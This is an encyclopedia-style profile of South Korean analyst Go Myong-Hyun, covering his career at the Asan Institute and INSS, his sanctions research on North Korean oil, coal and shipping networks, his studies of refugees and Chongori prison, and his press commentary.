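# Go Myong-Hyun: career, research and public commentary, from the Asan Institute to the Institute for National Security Strategy

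## Education, posts and the move to the Institute for National Security Strategy

Go Myong-Hyun (고명현, also written Myong-Hyun Go) is a South Korean policy analyst who works on North Korea, economic sanctions and, more recently, hybrid threats, in which states or other actors combine military and non-military pressure, such as cyberattacks and influence campaigns. He studied economics, statistics and policy analysis in the United States, and his early research was in public health, on why teenagers smoke and how disease spreads from place to place. For most of his documented career he worked at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a private think tank in Seoul. Sometime between January 2024 and January 2025 he left for the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS, 국가안보전략연구원), also in South Korea, where he became a senior fellow and director of the Hybrid Threat Research Center. Unrelated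 institutes in Israel and the United States also use the initials INSS.

### The two institutes

Asan describes itself as a think tank that aims to be independent. Its statement of purpose, printed at the front of 노, 차 and 홍 (2023), *한미 미사일지침 개정과 한국의 국방력 발전 방향*, a report on South Korea's missile guidelines and defence capability, lists its main fields as unification, diplomacy and security, then governance, then public policy and philosophy. The founder and honorary chairman is Chung Mong-joon (정몽준), a former lawmaker from the family that built the Hyundai group. Go and six co-authors thank Chung for his interest and Asan for its funding in 베넷, 최 and colleagues' *북핵 위협, 어떻게 대응할 것인가*, a joint study with the American research organisation RAND on how to respond to North Korea's nuclear weapons. Asan therefore funds research of its own choosing, but the acknowledgement does not show who funds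 Asan.

Asan is private but has ties to the government. The missile report by 노 and colleagues grew out of work by an army colonel, whom Asan hosted as a visiting fellow from December 2021 to May 2022 under a programme it ran with the South Korean Army. The report includes a notice that its views belong to the authors alone, not to the army or the institute.

INSS is a government-funded institute under the National Intelligence Service (NIS), South Korea's main intelligence agency, and researches diplomacy, security and defence at the government's request. This description comes from Jang's *'Former NIS Agent' Yuseong Ok, New Chairman of the National Security Strategy*, a newspaper report on a change of leadership at the institute in February 2023. The incoming chairman, Yoo Seong-ok, had worked on North Korea in the NIS and its predecessor from 1986 to 2012, had led the agency's psychological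 warfare unit, and had headed INSS until July 2016. A court had sentenced him to prison for his part in a scheme to post articles online supporting the government of the day, and he received a special pardon in December 2022. The institute's new president, Han Seok-hee, came from a university, though he had worked on the election campaign of Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president.

The Washington Times calls INSS a civilian think tank affiliated with the NIS, a milder description than Jang's but compatible with it. The institute answers to an intelligence agency, but it also does a good deal in public. Its head briefs reporters, and Go has lectured abroad under his INSS title. For readers of Go's work, the practical difference is that the government can request research from INSS on questions it chooses, while a fellow at Asan works for a private employer with its own outlook and founder.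 This does not make Go a spokesman for the NIS, and it is unknown whether the agency has any say over what he publishes. It is still a reason to check which institute he belonged to when he wrote or said something, although this is harder to establish than it should be.

### Degrees and early posts

The fullest account of Go's education is the CV on his English staff page, *Go Myong-Hyun*, at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies. He received a BA in economics-mathematics from Columbia University in New York in 1999 and an MA in statistics there in 2001. He was a graduate researcher at Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank, in 2000 and a research intern at the United Nations Development Programme in 2000 and 2001. From 2001 to 2004 he was a senior research assistant in Columbia's Social Intervention Group.

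He then went to the Pardee RAND Graduate School in Santa Monica, California, which is part of RAND and teaches policy analysis, the use of economics, statistics and related tools to compare government policy options. The CV lists him as a teaching assistant there in 2007 and 2008 and dates his PhD to 2010. It does not say when he enrolled, which leaves 2004 to 2007 unaccounted for. It also omits the title and subject of his dissertation, which have not been found elsewhere.

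Go and the same four other researchers wrote two articles on adolescent smoking that date from the year of his doctorate. His dissertation may have been on the same subject, but that is only a guess.

The article that Go led examines why teenagers who smoke tend to have friends who smoke. Researchers usually attribute this to peer influence, meaning that teenagers start smoking because their friends do. But young smokers may instead choose other smokers as friends, which researchers call selection. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate the two, because both produce groups of friends who smoke. Researchers have to follow the same teenagers over time to see whether the friendships or the smoking changed first. An influential 1994 study by Ennett and Bauman concluded that influence and selection contribute about equally to the similarity within groups of friends. Go, Green and colleagues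 (2010) set out to replicate part of that study in *Peer influence and selection effects on adolescent smoking*.

The distinction matters for policy because, if influence is the main factor, persuading one teenager to quit should also help that teenager's friends. If selection is the main factor, the benefit largely stops with the teenager who quits, whose friendships may change as a result.

In the companion article, *Friendship Networks and Trajectories of Adolescent Tobacco Use*, Pollard, Tucker and colleagues (2010) used six years of data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, an American survey that follows the same people over time. They found six patterns of smoking among the participants. Some never smoked, some smoked steadily at a low or a high level, some increased early, others increased late, and some cut down. The team then related these patterns to the participants'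 friendships by combining two techniques that usually appear in separate literatures. Social network analysis maps who is tied to whom, and trajectory analysis groups people by how their behaviour develops.

After his doctorate, Go was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Asan's CV lists him at the Semel Institute, and its biography lists him at the "Neuropsychiatry Institute", a slightly garbled version of the same institute's older name. He worked there on the geospatial analysis of communicable disease, according to *Dr. Go Myong-Hyun*, his profile at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Researchers in this field map cases of a disease and study how distance and contact between neighbouring places affect its spread.

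None of this concerns North Korea, but Go carried his methods over to his later work on the country. An undated speaker's biography for the Asan Plenum, a conference held by the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, names two of his publications, a 2016 report on North Korea's overseas network and a 2017 Korean-language study of deaths and disease in Chongori prison. The report required mapping ties between people and firms, and the study applied epidemiology to a North Korean prison. In the biography, the institute describes his approach as quantitative work on traditional security and on non-traditional security, which covers dangers other than military attack, such as disease or forced migration.

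### At Asan

Go's CV has no entry for Asan, so it does not show when he joined. The earliest trace of him there is an issue brief of 30 November 2013 comparing the sanctions on North Korea with those on Iran, which is listed under his name on his Korean staff page, the Asan Institute for Policy Studies' *고명현 선임연구위원*. Outsiders sometimes write for think tanks, so the byline alone does not prove that he worked there. However, a second brief, of 8 August 2014, on young North Korean refugees in the South, gives his rank at Asan as research fellow (연구위원). He therefore joined after taking up the UCLA post in 2010, very probably by November 2013 and by August 2014 at the latest.

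He was later promoted to 선임연구위원, which Asan translates sometimes as "senior research fellow" and sometimes as "senior fellow", between 2018 and November 2020. The Plenum biography, which cites work from 2017, lists him as a research fellow. So does *Myong-hyun Go*, his author page on the North Korea website 38 North, which cites work from 2018. By late November 2020, Asan was using the senior title in its label for his appearance in Arirang TV's *Biden's National Security Team Unveiled* (2020). The label is better evidence than the biography beneath it because it went with that broadcast, while Asan may use the same biography for many items and update it later.

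### Ties outside his main job

Go has also held several part-time or honorary positions. He is an adjunct senior fellow in the Energy, Economics and Security Program at CNAS and an associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. RUSI's *Dr Myong-Hyun Go* and the CNAS profile also list him as an adjunct professor at Korea University's School of Cybersecurity. 38 North lists him as adjunct faculty at the same university's Graduate School of Information Security, which is probably the same appointment under another name. In 2015 he was a Munich Young Leader, a member of a Munich Security Conference programme for younger foreign policy professionals. He has also sat on an advisory committee of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense.

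Asan's biography lists the ministry post but not the Korea University one, while the CNAS and RUSI biographies do the reverse. This probably reflects what each institution wanted to advertise, or when its staff last asked him for a biography. The biographies give no start or end dates for these posts, only the year of the Munich programme. The ministry post needs the most care, because Asan's biography calls him "currently" a committee member but the newest publication it lists is from 2020, so it does not show that he stayed on the committee after leaving Asan.

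The Korea University post also helps explain why a specialist in North Korean sanctions would run a centre on hybrid threats, a subject that is largely about cyberattacks and online influence campaigns. Go's interests had begun to shift well before he left Asan. He had a post in a cybersecurity faculty by about 2018, and Asan later added the "security and strategic dimensions of technology" to the description of his research.

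### Dating the move to INSS

Go moved from the Asan Institute to the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) sometime between 8 January 2024 and 8 January 2025. On the first date, the *Korea Times* article *NK Likely to Continue Provocations for Greater Leverage Before Elections* (Nam, 2024) quoted him on North Korean provocations ahead of South Korea's general election and identified him as a research fellow at Asan. On the second, the Institute for Security and Development Policy, a think tank in Stockholm, announced him as a new guest researcher and introduced him as a senior fellow at INSS and director of its Hybrid Threat Research Center (ISDP, 2025).

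The early limit is fairly firm, because Nam was quoting Go on events of that moment, and an employer named in a fresh news story deserves more trust than one on a standing web page. Nam may still have copied an old title from the files, as reporters sometimes do, and the story omits the "senior" that Go had held since at least 2020. CNAS republished an extract of the story with a note that also places Go at Asan, but the note adds no weight because it is only the opening of CNAS's own profile of him.

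The latest possible date for Go's move to INSS is also firm, but he probably moved some time earlier. He already directed a research centre when ISDP welcomed him for a month as a guest in Sweden. Such a visit takes time to arrange, and a newly hired director would be unlikely to leave for Stockholm in his first week. This suggests that he joined in 2024 rather than in the first days of 2025, but the inference rests on usual practice and cannot establish the month. It is also unclear whether INSS hired him to direct the centre or made him director after he arrived. No announcement of either appointment has been found.

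### Why several profiles mislead

More sources list Go's employer as Asan than as INSS. CNAS, RUSI and Asan itself all describe him in the present tense as a senior research fellow at Asan, while ISDP places him at INSS.

They are not three independent sources. The CNAS and RUSI biographies share whole sentences, including a mention of the North Korean regime's "long-term viability", so both plainly come from one text. That text lists Go as a senior research fellow and does not mention INSS, so it was written after his promotion and before his move, between 2018 and 2024. Neither institution has revised it since.

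The CNAS profile is the more misleading of the two because part of it is recent. The list of Go's appearances below the biography includes items on the joint appearance by the leaders of North Korea, China and Russia at China's Victory Day in September 2025, and on China's turn to host the APEC summit in 2026. CNAS staff were therefore still adding to the page at least eight months after ISDP had introduced him as an INSS director. They probably just didn't update the biography, since nothing else suggests that Go had returned to Asan in the meantime.

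Asan's English staff page has a similar but older error. The CV lists Go's UCLA post as "2010~Present", but the biography above it puts him at UCLA "previously". The biography is right, since CNAS also places his UCLA work before Asan. Asan's staff most likely copied the list from a CV Go wrote while still in Los Angeles and never updated it. The areas of expertise at the top of the page seem to date from the same time, because they include social networks, epidemiology and public health but not North Korea or sanctions, the subjects the biography covers most. The CV is still a good source for his degrees and for jobs that had ended by 2010, but it is no use for anything it describes as current.

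### Stockholm, and his post since then

In January 2025 Go began a stay at ISDP's Stockholm Korea Center to study hybrid threats in Northeast Asia and how countries might coordinate against them. He gave an online lecture on 27 January, and ISDP put the recording on its YouTube channel. The event notice, ISDP's *Hybrid Threats in Cyberspace and Northeast Asia* (2025), repeats his INSS title. It is unclear how long he stayed, as the announcement mentions only January.

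The webinar notice is the last dated statement from a host institution that places him at INSS. ISDP's online profile, *Go Myong Hyun*, is undated and reuses the wording of the January announcement, so it cannot show where he worked afterwards. Even a change from "is" to "was" in the profile would prove little, because an editor might put the whole biography into the past tense simply because his visit to ISDP had ended. There is no sign that Go has left INSS, but no source from 2026 confirms that he is still there.

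## Published research: North Korea, sanctions and hybrid threats

Nearly all of Go's published research on North Korea dates from his years at Asan, and most of it concerns sanctions. He and his colleagues usually worked from records compiled for other purposes, such as sanctions lists, company registers and customs files, and counted the entries or looked for links between them. The results depend on the quality of those records and on what the researchers assumed where the records were incomplete.

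Two of the four main sanctions studies list Go as the sole author. The other two, from 2016 and 2018, were published under institutional names. Go's biographies at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies and 38 North link him to both, but how much of either he researched or wrote is unknown. The Asan Institute also lists shorter briefs he co-wrote on North Korea's fourth nuclear test (2016, with four colleagues) and its abductions of foreigners (2018, with Ben Forney).

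### Why Iran faced heavier sanctions

In *North Korea as Iran's Counterfactual*, Go asked why North Korea was under far less pressure than Iran, even though international sanctions on both countries over their nuclear programmes had begun in 2006 with the same aim. In November 2013 Iran agreed to roll back key parts of its nuclear programme in return for partial sanctions relief. North Korea had tested its third nuclear device earlier that year.

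Go compared the sanctions on North Korea with those on Iran. Sanctions are mostly legal text, which is hard to measure, so he counted the people and organisations named on the United Nations, American and European Union sanctions lists and plotted the running totals. He warned against comparing the totals directly, because Iran exports oil, welcomes foreign investment and lets its citizens travel fairly freely, and so offers many more targets than North Korea, whose entire foreign trade came to about $6 billion in 2012. He instead compared when the lists grew. Their growth was similar until 2010, after which the Iranian list grew sharply and the North Korean one did not, although North Korea had tested a second nuclear device in 2009.

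The EU drove much of the change. It embargoed Iranian oil, barred European insurers from covering Iranian ships and shut Iranian banks out of SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It never imposed more sanctions on North Korea than the UN required. Go's main explanation for the difference is that Iran had stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave other countries a framework for punishing its breaches, while North Korea had left in 2003. He adds that the United States and the EU saw themselves as possible targets of an Iranian bomb.

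Comparing trends only partly solves the problem Go identified. A country with more targets also supplies more new names each year, so some of the gap after 2010 may still come from Iran's larger and more open economy. A count of names also can't show that sanctions produced the 2013 deal. 38 North's *Getting Tough on North Korea* (2017) also judges that Iran faced tougher sanctions, but rejects Iran as a model because Iran had far more to lose. If so, sanctions as tough as Iran's might have achieved much less in North Korea.

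The appendix to this 2013 brief includes EU measures from 2014, so the posted text must be a later version.

### From company records to evasion routes

The next study, *In China's Shadow* (2016), looked for sanctions targets that the existing lists missed. The Asan Institute produced it with C4ADS, an American nonprofit that analyses data on conflict and security, and two anonymous private foundations paid for it. The researchers started from a 2014 finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 84% of the entities the UN had sanctioned over North Korea were inside the country, while most of those helping it evade sanctions were registered abroad.

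The team began with 39 ships that UN experts and the news site NK News had linked to North Korea. They looked up each ship's owner and managers in Equasis, a shipping database, and then searched company registers for those firms' directors and shareholders. Finally, they added the other companies these people ran and the ships those companies held. The resulting network contained 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies.

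The *Pole Star*, one of the ships the team started with, led to its main case. The ship's listed owner was "Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping". The Hong Kong register had no company by that exact name, so the team took it to be Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping, whose sole owner was a Chinese businesswoman, Ma Xiaohong. She also chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group, a trading conglomerate with offices in the border city of Dandong. Customs records showed that one company in the group imported $360.5 million of goods from North Korea and exported $171 million there between January 2011 and September 2015. The exports included two shipments of aluminium oxide worth $253,219. The material has ordinary industrial uses, but it also resists corrosion in the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

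The $532 million of trade was not necessarily illegal. The researchers point out that they often had no payment records and that sanctions left much of North Korea's trade untouched. A shared director or address is a lead for investigators, who would still have to prove a violation. Of the 248 companies in the network, 160 were in Hong Kong, which the team attributes to easier access to data there.

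The study also has no comparison group. Six firms acted as company secretary, the officer who handles a company's legal paperwork, for 82 of the Hong Kong companies. The team treats this clustering as suspicious, and it may be, but it is hard to know how unusual the clustering is without figures for ordinary Hong Kong companies.

Asan linked the report on its website to The New York Times' *China Announces Inquiry Into Company Trading With North Korea* (2016), but this does not establish that the report prompted the inquiry. In a follow-up, C4ADS (2017) counted only 5,233 Chinese companies that traded with North Korea from 2013 to 2016. This supports the first report's idea that action against a fairly small number of firms could do real damage.

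The Asan Institute's *The Rise of Phantom Traders* (2018), which examines Russian oil exports to North Korea, goes further than the 2016 study because its records follow the oil from sale to delivery. Official Russian statistics valued these exports at $1.7 million in 2016 and $4.7 million in 2017. A defector who had worked for Office 39, which raises foreign currency for the regime, gave a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 tons a year. The paper uses Russian customs records from a private data provider to check which account was more accurate.

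They started with the seller, Independent Petroleum Company (IPC), a Russian firm that the US Treasury had sanctioned in June 2017 for shipping more than $1 million of oil to North Korea. They identified three IPC customers with North Korean ties. Korea Petroleum United General Corporation gave an address in Pyongyang. Pro-Gain Group Corporation, whose Taiwanese owner the Treasury sanctioned in 2018, used addresses in Taipei and Samoa. Velmur Management, a Singapore company, is alleged in an American court complaint to have bought IPC oil with money from North Korean banks.

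| Buyer | 2015 (tons) | 2016 (tons) | 2017 (tons) | Total (tons) | Of which by land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Petroleum United | 165,275 | 833 | 0 | 166,109 | 37,026 |
| Pro-Gain | 27,550 | 340,896 | 8,683 | 377,129 | 94,298 |
| Velmur | 0 | 5,081 | 74,560 | 79,641 | 17,378 |
| All three | 192,825 | 346,810 | 83,244 | 622,878 | 148,702 |

Each company dominated the purchases for about a year before another replaced it. The team suspected that IPC or North Korea was rotating buyers to hide the trade.

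They then checked where the oil went. The customs declarations for the land shipments gave China as the destination, but the delivery point was Khasan, a Russian border village, or Tumangang, the North Korean village across the river. Khasan has no port for tankers but has a railway bridge into North Korea, so oil arriving there was almost certainly not bound for China. Among thousands of IPC transactions with buyers in dozens of countries, only those of Pro-Gain and Velmur listed Khasan.

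Most of Pro-Gain's oil was delivered at Vladivostok, a port so busy that the team could not tell from a delivery there where a tanker went next, so they had to find a specific ship. Equasis listed Pro-Gain as the owner of a small tanker from April 2015 to April 2016. Under its previous, South Korean owner, the tanker had broadcast its position almost every day. On 20 December 2015, four days before Pro-Gain began buying steadily for delivery at Vladivostok, the tanker stopped reporting a destination. Over the next four months its signal came on only 20 times, always near Vladivostok or in waters around the Korean peninsula. A Pyongyang company then bought the ship and renamed it *Kum Un San 3*.

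The tanker apparently kept carrying oil for Pro-Gain. Pro-Gain bought 2,400 tons from an IPC subsidiary on 16 August 2016, and port records show that the *Kum Un San 3* arrived in Vladivostok from the North Korean port of Songjin three days later. The ship could carry 2,889 tons, enough for the whole purchase. An earlier visit, in June, matches no recorded purchase. The team attributes this gap to the many customs entries that lack the buyer's name, an explanation that is plausible but impossible to check.

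The team concluded from these records that IPC had sold North Korea as much as 622,878 tons of refined oil, worth $238 million, in three years. That would be about a third of the country's refined oil imports, if the American estimate of total imports is right. The evidence is strongest for the deliveries by land. The 129,083 tons that the Pyongyang company bought for shipment by sea probably went to North Korea too, which brings the well-supported amount to about 278,000 tons. Most of the doubt concerns Pro-Gain's 282,831 tons by sea, of which the August cargo is less than 1%. The team concedes that it has no conclusive proof for all the seaborne oil.

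The report also gives inconsistent values for IPC's sales to Velmur, nearly $75 million in the main text and $34.9 million in the appendix. Only the lower figure fits the $238 million total. Velmur bought 74,560 tons in 2017, so the higher figure is probably the tonnage misread as dollars.

The total also does not measure breaches of the UN's limit on refined oil, because the recorded sales ended before the Security Council first set a limit in September 2017. When the sales took place, the buyers had American sanctions to avoid.

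NK News' *Russia's oil shipments to North Korea 10 times more than declared* reported the findings with the caution "if accurate". Later evidence makes the sea route more credible but does not confirm the tonnage. Byrne, Byrne and Terzi (2024) used satellite images in *Blood and Oil* to show North Korean tankers loading at a port in Russia's Far East.

### Oil, coal and the end of "maximum pressure"

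The Trump administration's 2017 policy of "maximum pressure" used sanctions to try to force North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. *Not Under Pressure: How Pressure Leaked Out of North Korea Sanctions* (Go, 2020) compares estimates of North Korea's smuggling with the number of new American sanctions.

Go based his oil estimates on American observations of tankers calling at North Korean ports, which he took from the reports of the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions. The observations ran only to August in 2018 and to October in 2019, but the tankers came so regularly, every 1.55 days in 2018 and every 1.37 days in 2019, that he extended the trend to the end of each year. Assuming that the tankers were 70% full, he estimated deliveries of 7,410 barrels a day in 2018 and 10,156 in 2019, or roughly 2.7 million and 3.7 million barrels a year, compared with a UN cap of 500,000.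 If the tankers were 90% full, the 2019 total would have come close to the 4.5 million barrels a year that North Korea was thought to import before the cap.

In a footnote, Go concedes that the straight line is partly an artefact, because he added up ships' capacities rather than measured deliveries. He checked the 70% loading rate against one documented transfer, which filled the receiving tanker to about 67%. The 37% growth figure is more reliable than the totals, since an error in the loading rate would affect both years alike.

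For coal in 2018 he had no official annual total and built one himself:

revenue = total capacity of the ships × share of capacity used × trips per year × price per ton

An American advisory listed 49 ships with a combined capacity of 482,177 tons. UN records of 15 shipments suggested that the ships sailed 91% full. RUSI had tracked one ship that took 23 days to sail from North Korea to the Gulf of Tonkin. That voyage and UN records of loading and unloading dates implied three to six round trips a year. Go reduced the market price of $107 a ton by 20%, the discount he calculated from the case of the *Wise Honest*, a ship that Indonesia had seized. His estimate was $112 million to $225 million a year, with a midpoint of $169 million.

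The UN experts had a tonnage for 2019 from an unnamed government, which Go thought was probably the United States. It was 3.7 million tons from January to August, which he scaled up to 5.55 million for the year. The experts' report gave revenue of $550 million, at $100 a ton, but Go found a market price of about $78 and applied the same 20% discount, which gave $346 million.

His finding that coal revenue "may have doubled" compares a 2018 estimate from a model of the fleet with a 2019 figure from a government's observations. Revenue grew by about 54% if the top of his 2018 range is correct, and tripled if the bottom is. It very probably rose, but doubling is only the middle of that range.

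Over the same period, new US Treasury sanctions fell from 120 people, organisations, ships and aircraft in 2018 to 13 in 2019. The number of newly sanctioned ships fell from 42 to one, and that one had broken the rules in 2018. Meanwhile, the number of foreign-flagged tankers in the oil trade rose from 2 to 11. The UN experts recommended sanctions on 14 ships, but neither the Treasury nor the UN had acted on any of them.

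Go again measures pressure by counting sanctioned names, as he did in 2013, but the method is more reliable here because he compares the sanctions on one country from year to year and can show that Washington had not run out of targets. He concludes from the gap between violations and enforcement that Washington probably eased the pressure deliberately. He considers whether it was giving diplomacy a chance, and replies that there were 13 missile tests and no breakthrough in 2019. That is a good argument that restraint failed, but it is not direct evidence of the administration's motives. Two years of figures also cannot separate the effect of weaker American enforcement from that of Chinese and Russian help, which Go blames as well.

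Other researchers have continued to follow the trade. C4ADS and RUSI's *Black Gold* (2021), whose acknowledgements include Go, covers the breach of the oil cap in 2020. More recent figures appear second-hand in UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Exceeds UN Oil Import Cap by Seven Times*, a June 2026 article on data that South Korea's NIS gave to a lawmaker. Its multiple for oil is close to Go's for 2019, but its coal estimate of 1.5 million tons a year is far below his 5.55 million. These figures cover different years from Go's, so they can't be used to check his.

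### Refugees and prisoners

Go's training in public health shows most clearly in two studies of North Koreans themselves. In *Resettling in South Korea*, a 2014 Asan Institute brief, Sung Jiyoung (성지영) and Go asked why young refugees struggled in the South despite generous state support. They drew only on existing surveys and official statistics. One earlier study had found refugee boys 10.1 cm shorter than South Korean boys of similar age, and girls 7.2 cm shorter. In another, two thirds of 301 refugees had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Between 4.2% and 7.5% of refugee pupils in middle and high school dropped out each year, compared with 1.2% to 1.3% of South Korean students.

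The brief also returns to the subject of Go's work on teenage smoking. More than half of the young refugees in one survey lived with a single parent, and the authors suggest that weaker ties at home leave them more open to the influence of friends. They base this on general research about families because they had no data on the refugees' friendships. They recommend putting the scattered support programmes under one authority and continuing help well beyond the usual five years. The evidence is uneven, and the figure for young refugees' labour force participation comes from a survey of only 39 people.

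For the study of Chongori prison, which the Asan Institute for Policy Studies published in February 2017, Go and three co-authors (위혜승, 함건희 and 고민정) interviewed 20 former prisoners between June and September 2016. Earlier reports had relied on statements such as "one or two die every day", which cannot yield a reliable death rate. The team instead had each interviewee list the fellow prisoners they could remember, with details such as name, age and sentence, and only then describe what had happened to each one. The team counted a death only if the interviewee had seen it or could infer it from the circumstances, and left out hearsay.

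The lists covered 276 prisoners, of whom 67 had died (24.3%) and 184 had been ill (66.7%). Malnutrition affected 53 of the 66 who were ill before they died. Of the 41 prisoners from Hoeryong, the area around the prison, 3 died (7.3%), compared with 25.5% of those from elsewhere. The paper's explanation is that relatives nearby could bring food.

The 24.3% is not an annual death rate, because the interviewees were in prison at different times and for different periods. If each had observed their fellow prisoners for three years, it would correspond to about 9% a year. The authors make this distinction and leave annual rates to a later report, but they then present their figure alongside yearly death rates in Stalin's camps, which could lead readers to confuse the two. The figure may also be too high, because people remember a death more readily than an uneventful sentence. But prisoners who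 died could not be interviewed, and their lists might have shown a higher share of deaths.

The summary makes a larger error in putting malnutrition at 52.7% of the prisoners observed. That figure is the share of the 184 prisoners who were ill. The 97 with malnutrition were 35% of all 276 observed.

### Hybrid threats and technology

There is much less to read from Go's time at INSS. The main source is ISDP's notice of his online lecture in January 2025. It places hybrid threats in a "grey zone" where the line between peace and armed conflict is blurred. Go was to discuss which hybrid threats matter most in Northeast Asia, how they are changing the region's security, and how countries could counter them together. He was also to cover foreign interference campaigns in Korean cyberspace and the growing role of data in security. The notice names no country behind the campaigns and gives no cases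 or figures.

ISDP's *Recording available* (2025), posted the day after the lecture, repeats this description with some of the verbs changed to the past tense, so it is not evidence of what Go said. The only known source for that is the recording. No INSS paper under his name has been found, but he may have written some, since the institute may not publish all of its research.

The "security and strategic dimensions of technology" mentioned in his profile at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies are just as hard to connect to publications. The two works the profile names, *Not Under Pressure* and *The Rise of Phantom Traders*, are about sanctions. They rely heavily on ship tracking and trade databases, but only as research tools. No published statement by Go on artificial intelligence has been found.

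## Commentary in the press and on television

Go has commented on North Korea in opinion articles, newspaper interviews and broadcasts since at least January 2018. His earliest known broadcast is Arirang News' *Interactions between two Koreas as they prepare for 2018 Pyeongchang Olympics* (2018). Arirang, South Korea's English-language international broadcaster, has interviewed him more often than any other outlet. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast with Alex Gabuev in October 2020, he discussed what the coming American election might mean for North Korea.

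For many of these appearances, only the topic is known. For example, Asan's media log lists Go under the Financial Times article *Kim adopts trappings of royalty as he presents ‘princess’ to North Korea* (2022) but does not quote him.

Newspaper quotations are more informative, but a reporter picks a sentence or two from a longer conversation and often leaves out the question. The quotations show what Go said about an event on a given day, but not how sure he was or what qualifications he added. A view he repeats to different reporters months apart is more likely to be settled.

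### Negotiating with Pyongyang

Go wrote two articles for NK News on how the United States should negotiate with North Korea. The first, on 13 March 2018, appeared days after President Trump agreed to meet Kim Jong Un. Its headline advice was to be ready to walk away, and according to the summary, Trump should make sure that Pyongyang could not back out after extracting concessions. The second, on 4 April 2019, appeared five weeks after Trump left a summit with Kim in Hanoi without a deal. In it, Go called an "all-or-nothing" offer a dead end, and according to the NK News summary, only a step-by-step approach would work.

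The two articles address different questions, when to refuse a deal and what kind of deal to offer, so they don't show that Go softened in between. A negotiator can propose small steps and still leave if the other side won't commit to them. Small steps also limit the damage if North Korea cheats, because Washington will have made only one stage's concessions.

The 2018 condition that Pyongyang must be unable to back out is harder to reconcile with a staged deal, which lets either side stop after any stage. The two are most compatible if North Korea's early steps are hard to reverse and America's are easy to reverse. For example, rebuilding a demolished reactor takes years, while Washington can quickly reimpose its own sanctions. UN sanctions would be harder to restore because China and Russia can veto new ones. It is unclear whether Go had such an exchange in mind. Editors usually write headlines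 and summaries, which give an article's thesis without its reasoning.

Being ready to walk away also helps only if a deadlock hurts the other side more. Go later found in his sanctions research that smuggling grew in 2019 while American enforcement fell, which would have made it easier for North Korea to wait.

His argument against an all-or-nothing approach was common by then. Moon Chung-in, an adviser to South Korea's president, had made it three weeks earlier in Reuters' *'All-or-nothing' US approach toward North Korea won't work* (2019). So had Joseph Yun, a former American envoy. *Ex-US envoy opposes Trump's North Korea approach* (Yi, 2019) reported that he wanted some sanctions lifted to draw Kim into dismantling his arsenal. But Yun also dismissed Trump's line that no deal is better than a bad one as rhetoric and thought the two sides could have "salvaged something" in Hanoi, which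 was quite different from Go's advice the year before.

Other writers doubt that concessions work at all. An article in The National Interest (2021) cites the six-party talks of the 2000s, in which the United States met several North Korean demands but made no progress. Rocco Santurri, a US Army reservist who works on national security in Korea, argues in *The elephant's gambit* (2026) that Seoul and Washington should ignore North Korea altogether.

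In July 2023, Go told the Korea Times that North Korea's "ultimate, unchanging goal" was US recognition as a nuclear state (Jung, 2023, *Is North Korea ready to talk?*). This complicates his 2019 position. If he is right, Pyongyang has good reason to accept the early steps of a deal and stop before the last one.

That problem is now a practical one. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a phased plan for denuclearization to Trump in June 2026, according to *Korean Peninsula Update, June 30, 2026*, a bulletin from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. Kim had said in February that he was open to dialogue if the United States dropped its demand for denuclearization. This is close to what Go's 2023 remark would suggest.

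The rest of what Go said in that interview has held up less well. He described North Korea as "cornered and isolated" and thought it might have concluded that it could now gain more from talks than from further weapons tests, but no breakthrough followed. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, argues in *The prospects and limits of US-North Korea diplomacy* that Pyongyang is under no real pressure to negotiate and has more resources and outside support than at any time since the late 1980s. Lankov was writing after changes abroad had strengthened North Korea's position, so his argument does not show that Go misread the situation in the summer of 2023. But the opening Go saw did not last, and Lankov expects the United States to have to concede far more than before.

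### Who drives escalation

In *Strategic escalation*, an analysis for NK News on 16 November 2022, Go examined why North Korea and the American-South Korean alliance kept escalating. By his count, North Korea had launched more missiles in two months than under Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il combined. On 2 November one of them, an anti-aircraft missile based on a Soviet design, flew south of the Northern Limit Line, the maritime border between the Koreas. He called this a first. According to the article's summary, the escalation resulted from goals that both sides were pursuing, and neither wanted to reach the point of no return.

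Other writers put more of the blame on one side. The South China Morning Post's *US, South Korea should ease up on their military drills*, an opinion piece from the same autumn, faults the allies for starting their largest joint air drills despite North Korean warnings and then extending them. 9DASHLINE's *Nuke for nuke* presents escalation as a deliberate choice by Kim, who could use it to test South Korea's readiness and America's commitment. Go's explanation allows for both motives, but it is less useful to a government deciding whether to cancel an exercise, because the decision depends on how much each side contributes to the escalation.

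His point about restraint has held up through some serious incidents. On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones flew over South Korea for hours, and South Korean jets and helicopters failed to bring them down. A year later, North Korea was rearming its guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip of land between the two countries. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that tit-for-tat moves could start an unwanted crisis like the one in 2015, when a North Korean landmine injured South Korean soldiers.

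None of this had led to war by late 2026. This only weakly supports Go's view, since the outcome would be the same if one side had been reckless but lucky. War could also start by accident even if both sides showed restraint. President Lee was warning of accidental clashes in November 2025, according to a CNAS (2025) notice for one of Go's interviews.

### Threats and provocations

South Korean activists had been sending balloons with leaflets against Kim across the border, and Pyongyang had responded with threats. Go told the Washington Times that "there is not a high correlation" between threats and their execution (Salmon, *Hot Air over Koreas*, 10 November 2023). He also doubted that the leaflets did much, since one landing on a North Korean's head would not turn that person into a "freedom fighter".

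Strictly, a correlation would compare how often North Korea acts after a threat with how often it acts without one. Go gave no figures, and he then made a simpler claim, that Pyongyang often does not do what it says. Both claims may be true, but the second does not imply the first. Suppose North Korea attacked after one threat in ten, and in only one of every hundred comparable periods without a threat. Nine threats in ten would be empty, but an attack would still be ten times as likely after a threat as without one. A simple count also gives a missile launch and a rude speech the same weight.

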